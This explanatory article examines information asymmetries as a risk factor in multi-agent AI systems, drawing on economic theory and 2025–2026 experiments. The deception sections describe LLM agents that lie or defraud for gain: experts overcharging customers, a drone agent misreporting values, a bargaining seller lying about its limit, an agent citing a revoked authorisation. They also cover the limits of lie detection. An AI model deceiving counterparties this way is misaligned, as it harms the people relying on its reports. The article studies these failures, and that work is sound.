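# Information asymmetries as a risk factor in multi-agent AI systems

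## What the 2025 report says about information asymmetries

An information asymmetry exists when interacting agents have different information relevant to a joint action. For example, the seller of a used car knows about faults that the buyer doesn't. Economists have long studied such gaps between people and between firms. These asymmetries now matter for AI agents too, which are software systems that pursue goals with some autonomy, because companies have begun to deploy them in groups and on behalf of different people. Most of these agents run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that produce text.

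*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), or the "Hammond report", presents a taxonomy of the ways groups of AI agents can fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation published it in February 2025, and its 44 authors come from universities, research institutes and AI companies. The report distinguishes three failure modes. Miscoordination happens in common-interest settings, where all agents want the same outcome but fail to reach it. Conflict happens in mixed-motive settings, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. It includes any outcome that could be improved for some agents without making others worse off, so overfishing counts as well as war. Collusion is cooperation between agents that society wants to compete, as when pricing algorithms keep petrol prices high.

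The report lists information asymmetries as one of seven "risk factors", mechanisms that can lead to several of these failures largely regardless of the agents' incentives. For example, missing information can cause two ambulances from the same service to go to the same address, or two insurers to fight a lawsuit that both would rather have settled. The factors also overlap. An asymmetry may start a conflict that feedback between the agents then escalates and a lack of trust prolongs. Much of this is forecast. Lewis Hammond, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research director, wrote in *New Report*, the foundation's announcement of the work, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

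Hammond and colleagues describe three instances of the problem. Communication constraints can keep agents from sharing information even when they have a common goal. In bargaining, an agent that does not know the other side's limits must weigh a better price against the risk of refusal, so deals that would have suited both fall through. An agent may also gain by deceiving others whose interests differ from its own. They say of bargaining failures that "general advances in AI may not solve such problems by default", because the trouble comes from incentives and not from a lack of ability. For common-interest failures, however, they expect that better communication and reasoning will tend to help.

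### The used-car market

The report's leading example comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which showed how a market can vanish even though every sale would benefit both parties. Suppose that each car is worth between 0 and 1,000 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and one and a half times as much to a buyer. An owner who values a car at 800 and a buyer who values it at 1,200 could trade at 1,000, and each would gain 200. The average combined gain from a sale, across all cars, is 250.

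If only the owners can tell the cars apart, every car sells at the same price. At a price of 600, only owners who value their cars at 600 or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 300 to their owners and 450 to buyers. Cutting the price to 450 doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market and the rest are worth an average of only 337.50 to buyers. At any price *p* up to 1,000, the cars on offer are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to buyers, who therefore lose a quarter of what they pay on average. Above 1,000, every car is for sale, but the average car is worth only 750 to a buyer. Nobody buys, because buyers would lose money on average at any price.

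Whether the market collapses depends on the size of the gains from trade. If a car were worth *k* times as much to a buyer as to its owner, buyers paying a price *p* would get a car worth *kp*/2 to them on average, so trade would resume once *k* exceeded 2.

The owner of a good car wants to reveal its condition, but every owner would claim that their car is good, so buyers have no reason to believe it. Ability alone may therefore not help, because buyers have no more reason to believe a brilliant sales agent than a dull one. An agent that could learn as much from inspecting a car as its owner knows would restore the market, but it would do so by removing the asymmetry.

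Shared ignorance does not prevent trade. If the owners know no more about their cars than the buyers do, an owner expects a car to be worth 500 and a buyer expects 750. Any price in between suits both, so every car sells. The lecture notes *Ec515 Module14*, from Northwestern University's Kellogg School, contain the same example with values from 0 to 1, and Akerlof likewise found that trade returns when both sides hold the same estimates.

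An inability to make binding promises is also a separate problem, which Hammond and colleagues list as its own risk factor. A seller may know everything about a buyer who offers to pay next month, and refuse because the buyer would gain by defaulting. In practice the two problems are connected. A warranty can convince buyers that a car is sound, but only if the seller cannot back out of it.

Information asymmetries also arise between an agent and its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) extends this long-studied economic problem to AI systems in which one agent supervises others. The supervisor may lack information about a sub-agent's characteristics before delegating (hidden information) or about its actions afterwards (hidden action). It could demand every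 document and reasoning step, but the text might exceed what it can process at once, and reading it all would defeat the purpose of delegating. If the sub-agent's aims also diverge from the supervisor's, the result is "agency loss", the difference between what the principal intended and what it got.

Incentives can narrow that distance. In the paper's example, a mine owner cannot observe how hard a miner works. The owner earns 1,000 on average under a fixed wage, because the miner shirks, and about 1,433 with a bonus of 100 for a rich find. The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and its evidence that LLM agents have divergent aims comes largely from scenarios staged by other researchers. Hammond and colleagues deliberately leave out the alignment of single agents and focus on what happens between agents. For example, a buyer would still be unable to trust the claims of a sales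 agent that was perfectly faithful to its owner.

### When all agents want the same thing

A common-interest setting in the strict sense requires agents to have identical preferences over outcomes. This includes agents that win or lose as a team, but not agents that each want the same prize for themselves. In practice, the most likely case is a single principal who assigns several agents to one task. If the agents can communicate freely, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow it, since the leader gains nothing by lying. Coordination therefore fails only if something limits communication. Hammond and colleagues name limits of space, when there is too much information to send, and of time, when the decision cannot wait for the message.

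Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested how a limit on message length affects two agents with different information. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and the other knew which entry mattered. To cover every possible question about 64 entries, the table holder has to send on the order of 64 bits. If the other agent asks first, 6 bits for the question and 1 for the answer are enough. With a limit of 64 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), two models from the Qwen family answered all 100 cases when the agent with the question spoke first, and 74 when the table holder sent what fitted. A more compact encoding of the table eliminated this difference in the 50 cases tested.

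Agents can also lose information they need when they share summaries instead of facts. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Asked how likely the two are to match, each agent correctly answers 50 per cent, and combining their answers doesn't show whether the customer got the right connector. In a more elaborate version of this task, agents got 44 of 60 cases right when they exchanged only probabilities and all 60 right when they shared the facts. The Qwen models' probabilities were exact, so better estimates could not have raised the lower score.

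Groups often leave facts unsaid even when they have the room and time to share them. Social psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer and members can find the right one only by pooling the facts that each holds alone. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for LLM agents. In one of them, four agents choose a destination in an emergency without being told that their information differs. All of them know that West City, across a bridge, has well-stocked hotels, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent alone knows that the river is just below the bridge. Another knows that a dam upstream is about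 to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which the agents can still reach by its driveway.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves and adapted five from studies of human groups. For the rest, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates and kept the 57 that agents got right at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own share. They then tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. After discussion, groups with distributed facts averaged 30.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The best group, made up of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, reached 67.1 per cent, 31 percentage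 points below the same model working alone with all the facts.

To find the cause, the researchers changed how the agents talked on 18 of the tasks.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1, correct | Gemini-2.5-Flash, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent offers one or two relevant facts and a doubt about the leading option, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
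| Every agent's information goes into the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to an earlier step, in which agents do not consider what others might know but have not mentioned, and agree too soon on the option favoured by the facts they all have. Even when instructed to share all information, GPT-4.1 reached only 46.7 per cent on three tasks.

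The headline figure of 30.1 per cent describes a hard case, not the failure rate of ordinary teamwork, because the filter selects tasks in which an agent's own facts mislead it. People find these tasks hard too. On the three handmade ones, human groups scored 38.5 per cent after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people with full information. The problem persists in a model newer than those in the original test. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report that DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 43.1 per cent after plain discussion and 95.4 per cent with full information. When a controller chose who spoke next and what to ask for, two of its four versions reached 100 per cent.

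This only partly fits the Hammond report's optimism about common-interest settings. Stronger individual reasoning has not reliably closed the gap, but better rules of conversation have closed most of it. These rules can work because no agent here has a reason to resist them.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of a group in which nearly every agent starts out wrong. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its disagreement with probability *c*, and if it does, it comes to accept the majority's answer with probability *a*. If it speaks up, the visible dissent corrects beliefs at a net rate *γ*. The correct minority grows only if (1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). For example, if *γ* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.6, the group recovers only if its members hide their disagreement less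 than a quarter of the time.

Across nine LLMs, discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold, though the pattern was unclear on one of the four benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, hid their disagreement less often. But they tended to share only the evidence for their own answer, so the weaker GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion. Hidden disagreement is probably only part of the explanation. Forcing agents always to go along with the majority nearly eliminated the gain from discussion, but forcing them always to speak up improved only one of four models.

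Some of the damage from information asymmetries doesn't show in the agents' answers. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, split entirely reliable medical facts among agents and compared them with a system that had all the facts. The agents' shared record of the facts was about 34 per cent worse, but their accuracy on the question at hand was only 7 to 12 per cent lower. The gaps in the record go unnoticed until a later question depends on them.

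### Working with unfamiliar partners

For cases where agents cannot exchange enough information, Hammond and colleagues point to few-shot and zero-shot coordination, the ability to work with unfamiliar partners after little or no joint experience. This is difficult because partners may choose strategies from different equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does, so a designer doesn't need to know who the opponent will be. There is no such guarantee when agents have to work together. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but each is safe only if the other driver has picked the same one.

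The Hammond report includes a small demonstration with two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5. One was trained on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the unmodified models. The result shows that agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a sound rule. It is weak evidence of how often real systems would conflict, because the experimenters deliberately chose conventions that clash.

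Proposed methods include reasoning about what a partner believes, learning common conventions, and training with many different partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with many partners often fails to work reliably with partners the agent has never met. Their method exposes agents to a wider range of imperfect partners and did better, including with people.

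LLMs have not done well here so far, despite being trained on so much text about how people behave. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that frontier models struggle even in minimal environments, largely because they understand the coordination problem poorly and reason weakly about their partner's beliefs. Longer tasks are harder still. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) covers 13 LLMs in teams of identical copies. At the hard level, Gemma-4-31B-it had a coordination score of 0.7 per cent when given only the rules of the game, and 8.8 per cent when also given coordination rules and cues during play.

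Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the earlier research concerns simple common-interest games, and they expect complex mixed-motive settings to be much harder. In those settings, an unfamiliar agent may make an unexpected move because it follows a different convention or because it has a different aim, and other agents have to find out which before they can respond sensibly.

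## Cheap talk and deception between agents

An agent can ask an unfamiliar partner about its aims, but the partner may gain by lying. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked by the receiver. Such messages can still be informative. A driver who signals a left turn to avoid a collision is believable, because a false signal would gain the driver nothing. A used-car seller's assurance that the car is sound is not believable, because a lie could help sell it. Most interactions fall between these two. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much information such messages convey as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge.

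### How much cheap talk can convey

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) sets out a simple version of the model. A sender observes the state, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, and the sender wants it to equal the state plus a fixed bias *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal. For example, the state could be the fraction of a client's savings that belongs in the stock market, and the sender could be an adviser who earns commission on stocks.

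Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the client believed the adviser's number, the adviser would add 0.1 to it. If the client learned to subtract 0.1, the adviser would add 0.2. Reporting the exact number honestly is therefore not an equilibrium, but sending a vaguer message can be.

Let the adviser say only "low" or "high", with the split at some state *t*. A client who hears "low" knows that the state is between 0 and *t* and chooses the midpoint, *t*/2. A client who hears "high" chooses (1 + *t*)/2. An adviser who observes exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise advisers just to one side of the split would want to switch. The adviser's ideal action, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the client's two actions:

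*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 1/4

This gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*. For *b* = 0.1, the split is at 0.3 and the actions are 0.15 and 0.65. At a state of 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions. At a state of 0.2, it wants 0.3, and it truthfully reports "low" because that action is only 0.15 below what it wants, while exaggerating to "high" would overshoot by 0.35.

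With more than two messages, the same condition at each boundary makes every interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the first has length *ℓ*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *ℓ* must be positive, an equilibrium with *N* distinct messages exists only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. Two messages therefore require a bias below 0.25, and three require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083, so at most two are possible when *b* is 0.1. When the bias is 0.25 or more, an adviser who observes a state just below any split would rather say "high", so no split is an equilibrium and the messages convey no information.

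These are upper limits. A "babbling" equilibrium always exists too, in which the client ignores the adviser and the adviser therefore has no reason to say anything informative. With *b* = 0.1, the client loses 0.083 on average under babbling and 0.031 with two messages. The adviser loses 0.041 with two messages, but would lose only 0.01 if the client knew the exact state. Both would gain from full honesty, but the adviser cannot credibly promise it.

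### Lying, misleading and withholding

Hammond and colleagues define deception as "taking actions designed to mislead others". One way to do this is to lie, which means asserting something one believes to be false in order to mislead. A true statement can also mislead, as when a seller says that a car passed last year's inspection but knows that its brakes have since failed. Withholding, or leaving out relevant information, is deceptive if its purpose is to create or preserve a false belief. An agent that openly refuses to reveal its budget is therefore not deceiving anyone. The adviser who says only "low" withholds the exact state, but the client still draws the right conclusion.

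In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by LLM agents, an agent learned that an authorisation was no longer valid. It cited the authorisation anyway to obtain an immediate reward, and did not disclose the change. The agent had not invented anything, so a check for fabricated facts could have missed the deception.

Agents can also deceive without words. The Hammond report's case study is a 2023 experiment by Shearer and colleagues, in which a trading agent learned by trial and error to maximise its profit. Nobody programmed the agent to deceive, but pursuing profit was enough to lead it to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other traders rely on, and so mislead them about market conditions.

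### How honest AI advisers and experts are

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used the Crawford–Sobel model to test LLM advisers. They told eight models the state, the bias and the payoff rule, asked for a single message each time, and collected 39,569 messages. A statistical program played the receiver and learned how each model's messages related to the state. The table shows how much the messages revealed, on a scale from 0 per cent (nothing) to 100 per cent (the exact twentieth of the range containing the state). The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.

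| Bias *b* | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information revealed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 52.9% | 96.0% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 32.7% | 90.7% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 22.1% | 85.2% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 18.3% | 81.5% |

The models typically gave a precise number, the state plus their own bias, rather than a vague report. A model with a bias of 0.12 that saw a state of 0.50 would report 0.62. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

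Calling this report "truthful" is generous, because the number is false and its effect depends on who reads it. The statistical receiver learned to subtract the bias and recovered the state, but a receiver who took 0.62 at face value would choose exactly the action the sender wanted.

The experiment also doesn't show that the models would pass up a profitable deception. A sender with a bias of 0.12 lost 0.0144 on average by revealing everything to a receiver that had already learned its habits, and would have lost 0.0496 with the two equilibrium messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that candour was also the profitable choice, and that the results don't show what the models would do if vagueness were more profitable. Some models could have been as vague as the equilibrium requires. When told how many intervals it had, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20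 to 99 per cent of their messages, while the other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the textbook formula instead of working it out.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) note in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that people in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts, and that receivers sometimes trust biased messages too much. In their own experiment, small LLMs exchanged one-sentence, non-binding messages before each move in four repeated two-player games. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Average payoffs were higher with messages in all four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does.

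Talk may have helped there mainly by reducing erratic play. Most of the change came from two of the four models, which had been switching moves in more than nine rounds out of ten. In an earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), Lore and Heydari found that messages usually made cooperation rates steadier, even though the agents had been told to interpret each other's statements cautiously.

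LLM agents were much less honest in simulated markets for expert services. In these markets, such as medicine and car repair, the seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the treatment, and the customer may never find out which treatment was necessary. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 for both sides, with four experts and four customers in each market. A customer's problem was equally likely to be large or small, and solving it was worth 10. One treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while the other cost 6 and solved both. Experts posted a price for each treatment, and could then provide the cheaper one but charge for the more expensive one. A customer who did not visit an expert received 1.60.

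In theory, customers expect this fraud and look only at the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 to them on average. Competition should push the price down to 3, at which customers would gain 2 and take part. GPT-5.1 experts always planned the fraud, whether Erlei and Meub told them to maximise their own payoff or gave them no objective. But they charged 7 or 8 on average for the expensive treatment, so no customer came and the market collapsed, as the used-car market does. When a liability rule forced experts to solve the problem, all customers took part, though experts still overcharged.

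When the same agents met for 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers entered the market, but fraud continued. Erlei and Meub also let customers recognise experts they had dealt with before, which ought to reward honesty. This raised the customers' total earnings from 103 to 184 when experts had no stated objective, but with self-interested experts it cut them from 160 to 55, about half of what customers would have received by staying out of the market. Letting customers see which treatment they had received did not reliably help either. Both measures helped more consistently in comparable experiments with people.

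A sentence in the prompt had a larger effect. Experts told to care only about fairness towards the customer, or only about the combined payoff, rarely gave too little treatment. But the fairness experts often gave too much, and the combined-payoff experts lost money over the 16 rounds, so a business would have little reason to deploy them.

These results all come from one model, and the instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", so the experts may not have recognised their choices as cheating a customer. The contrast with the adviser benchmark, where the adviser had to state a number, is still a reason not to judge an agent's honesty by its statements alone. The experts could commit fraud just by picking a treatment and a price.

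### Strategy or error?

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one agent appears to lie to another for its own gain. Two drone agents explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator selects four cells and tells Agent 1 their true values. Agent 1 passes the values on to Agent 2, which has no other source of information. Agent 2 picks a cell first, and Agent 1 then picks from the rest. Both have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight runs of four rounds, 72 of the 128 values Agent 1 reported were false, with at least one false value in every run.

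The rules give Agent 1 a motive to lie. If the two best cells are worth 2 and 1, an honest report sends Agent 2 to the better one. If Agent 1 swaps the two values in its report, it can keep the better cell for itself, and the team still scores 3.

Huang and colleagues interpret the false reports as a calibrated response to these incentives, but the error totals alone are not enough to confirm this. The most common errors were reporting a 2 as a 1 and a 1 as a 2, which could come from an agent that confused similar values or from one that deliberately swapped the best two cells. Checking which cells an agent misreports is a better test. In every round of the one run that Huang and colleagues print in full, Agent 1 underreported the value of the best cell and overreported the value of a cell worth 1. Each time, Agent 2 took the overrated cell and Agent 1 took the best one, so Agent 1 finished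 with 8 points and Agent 2 with 4.

If two of the four reports in a round were wrong at random, the errors would fall on exactly those two cells one time in six, and would do so in all four rounds about once in 1,300 runs. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain this run. (The paper prints the run twice, and one of the 16 reports differs between the two versions, but the swaps are the same.) However, Huang and colleagues chose this run as an illustration and give only summary figures for the others.

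Huang and colleagues gave Agent 1 the same two goals in every run and report no control condition without a private payoff. An agent that cared only about the team's score, or that picked its cell first, would have no reason to swap values. If it still misreported about half of them, the cause would be confusion. Without that comparison, the 72 false reports out of 128 cannot be counted as lies.

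Other experiments have included such checks. *DecepEval* compares agents with and without an incentive to deceive, and deception was more common with the incentive in all three tasks. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents on 112 cases in which a company owes a customer something. The test first uses a neutral question to establish that the agent knows what the customer is entitled to, then introduces a reason to deny it, so ignorance cannot explain a false answer. It also separates agents that have only an incentive to deceive from agents explicitly instructed to do so.

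### Proposals for truthful AI

Hammond and colleagues (2025) discuss several ways to make AI agents more truthful, the first of which is training on more carefully selected and labelled data. There is now some direct evidence that training helps. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, fine-tuning for honesty reduced deception in agents with an incentive to deceive. The main weakness of training is that it leaves this incentive in place. A principal who profits from deception can choose a model without such training, and the other side usually cannot tell which model it faces.

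Lie detection looks for signs of deceit in a model's answers or internal activity. Hammond and colleagues called it "something of an open problem" in 2025. Later that year, *The Secret Agenda* put LLMs in a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. At a decisive moment, the other players ask the model to reveal its side, and it can either tell the truth and probably lose or lie and perhaps win. The study's subtitle describes current safety tools as "blind" to strategic lying. Even a reliable lie detector could miss deception by omission, and it would have limited use between rival firms, which are unlikely to give each other access to their models.

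An imperfect detector can still limit the damage from deception. Hammond and colleagues cite Wang and Wellman's 2020 study of spoofing, a tactic for misleading other traders about the market. Spoofers could adapt to evade increasingly good detectors, but doing so made their manipulation less effective. Similarly, odd spellings can get spam past a filter but make it less persuasive.

The third approach is to cross-check claims, either by having another agent challenge them or by comparing them with known facts. This requires an independent source, which Agent 2 in the relay experiment did not have. A record of past behaviour can partly replace such a source. In the sustainability game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in one condition can see how well their neighbours' actions have matched their declarations. Such a record works for promises, because everyone can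 later see whether an agent kept them, but not for a diagnosis that the customer can never assess. Agents also have to act on what they learn. Erlei and Meub found that customers kept going to self-interested experts despite their losses, as long as the price was low enough.

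## Bargaining when each side has private information

Two agents can miss a deal that would benefit both even if neither deceives the other. Suppose a seller places no value on an item it owns. A buyer values the item at somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the buyer knows this value, which is its reservation price, the most it will pay. The seller names one price, and the buyer accepts or refuses it.

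At a price *p*, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. The seller earns only 0.09 at a price of 0.9, because nine buyers in ten refuse it, and the same at a price of 0.1, because most buyers accept but pay little. The best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25.

Every buyer values the item more than the seller does, yet half of them refuse to pay 0.5. The loss is smaller when measured in surplus, the total gain from a trade (the buyer's value minus the seller's cost). The average surplus would be 0.5 if everyone traded, but it is 0.375 at the seller's best price, a loss of one quarter. If the seller knew each buyer's value, it could charge just under that amount and always sell, but it would then keep nearly all the surplus. Buyers therefore have a reason to keep their values private, even though doing so causes the loss.

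A seller who cuts the price after a refusal recovers some of the lost trades but gives buyers a reason to wait. A buyer who values the item at 0.6 gains 0.1 by paying 0.5 now, but 0.35 by waiting for a price of 0.25.

### The limits of any bargaining rules

Economists have asked whether better rules could let these deals go through. A mechanism is any set of rules that uses the agents' messages to determine whether they trade and at what price. Suppose the seller also has a private cost, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that some pairs should trade and others should not. The buyer knows the quality of the good, unlike in the used-car market, but the textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* points out that a market with few buyers and sellers can still fail.

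A simple mechanism is to split the difference. The buyer reports its value and the seller its cost to a mediator, and if the reported value is at least the reported cost, they trade at the price halfway between the two. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who faces an honest seller gains 0.16 on average by telling the truth. If it reports 0.53 instead, it trades less often but at lower prices, and gains 0.21 on average. The mechanism is therefore not incentive compatible, which would require that no agent gain by misreporting its private information.

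In one equilibrium where both sides shade their reports, a buyer with value *v* reports 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost *c* reports 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's only when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, so the agents miss every deal with a smaller surplus.

The mediator could instead do the shading itself, by asking for the true figures, applying the two formulas and trading on the results. Neither agent would then have a reason to lie, because the mediator already shades each figure by the amount that serves that agent best. The outcomes are the same as before, but the new rules are incentive compatible. This substitution works for any rules and any equilibrium, a result that economists call the revelation principle. To find the best that any bargaining can achieve, they therefore need to examine only incentive-compatible rules. The best of these sets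 an upper bound for all other rules, as the lecture slides *10 Mechanism Design* explain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no incentive-compatible rules can guarantee full efficiency if three conditions hold. Full efficiency means that trade happens whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, and only then. The first condition is that the two ranges of possible values overlap, so that either side might value the good more. The second is that both sides take part voluntarily, so neither expects to lose by it. The third is that no outsider subsidises the trade.

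To see why, suppose the rules in the example produced every worthwhile trade. A buyer with value *v* would then trade with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. If this buyer claimed a slightly lower value, *v* − *e*, it would get the same terms as a buyer who really had that value, but each trade would be worth *e* more to it. To keep it honest, the rules must therefore make its expected gain exceed the lower-value buyer's by at least *e* times that buyer's probability of trading. Adding up these steps from 0 to *v* gives an expected gain of at least *v*²/2, or 0.32 for a buyer with a value of 0.8.

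The average of *v*²/2 over all buyers is 1/6, and by the same reasoning sellers need another 1/6. Buyers and sellers must therefore receive a combined average of 1/3 to be honest, but the trades create an average surplus of only 1/6. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, a later paper on the theorem, also attributes the result to the "rents" that the rules must leave to agents with private information.

The theorem depends on all three conditions. If the buyer's value were always above 0.5 and the seller's cost always below it, a fixed price of 0.5 would suit every pair. If participation were compulsory, an entry fee that some agents would otherwise refuse could fund the payments needed to encourage honesty. An outside subsidy could cover the shortfall directly. The theorem also applies only to information that the other side cannot check.

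In this example, the best possible mechanism does no better than the shading equilibrium. Trade occurs only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4, which excludes 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades. Because the excluded trades are the least valuable, the expected surplus is 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84 per cent.

More skilled agents cannot raise that figure, because the calculation already assumes that both sides bargain as well as possible. The theorem therefore supports Hammond and colleagues' view that general progress in AI may not remove bargaining failures. But agents that told the truth even when lying would benefit them could exceed the bound, so it matters how LLM agents actually bargain.

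### How language-model agents bargain

In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of LLM agents haggle over groceries. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied which agents knew the other side's reservation price, which for a seller is the least it will accept. An agent that didn't know this price knew only the range it fell in. Each of five models played 320 games against a copy of itself, 80 in each of the four conditions.

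Deals closed in at least 97.5 per cent of games in every condition. The table shows how much of the available surplus the sellers obtained.

| Model | Both know | Only seller knows | Only buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1% | 28.7% | 68.2% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 28.1% | 63.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5% | 32.7% | 61.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.9% | 40.8% | 66.6% | 56.0% |
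| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6% | 41.7% | 64.3% | 59.6% |

The better-informed side took less than half of the surplus in these games, although in theory it should take most of it. Sellers who knew the buyer's limit ended up 15 to 19 percentage points worse off than in games where neither side knew the other's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious offer and the informed agent moved towards it. A seller could have ignored what it knew about the buyer, so its loss seems to reflect poor bargaining rather than a real advantage of ignorance.

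The informed agents did try to exploit their position. Another model rated their honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is a misleading claim and 2 is withholding information without misleading. When only one side was informed, its average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. Some agents lied outright. In one game where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept $1.32 for a loaf of bread said it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price.

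Training made the agents better at using what they knew. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The reward had no term for deception. After training, informed buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45 per cent of the surplus, and their honesty score fell by about 0.35 points. Informed sellers gained 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method, and their honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points.

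The more aggressive sellers pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money on the deals they accepted. The share of games that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points. The seller who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer faced the same trade-off between a higher price and a lower chance of a deal.

Training one model for both roles didn't restore cooperation. When this model played against itself, total surplus fell by up to 8 per cent of the amount available. When it sold to an untrained buyer, the loss reached 14 per cent. (The paper's main text gives the 14 per cent for two trained agents, but its detailed results assign it to the trained seller.)

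The high deal rates among untrained agents are consistent with the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which applies only when the ranges of the buyer's and seller's possible limits overlap. The ranges in this experiment never did. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. A price of $2.10 would have suited every pair, and both agents had enough information to work that out.

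### Delay, mistakes and missed gains

Agents that reach a deal in most negotiations can also do so inefficiently. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between a manufacturer-like seller and a buyer who privately knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The two took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. The researchers compared the results with an equilibrium in which both sides reason perfectly from what they know.

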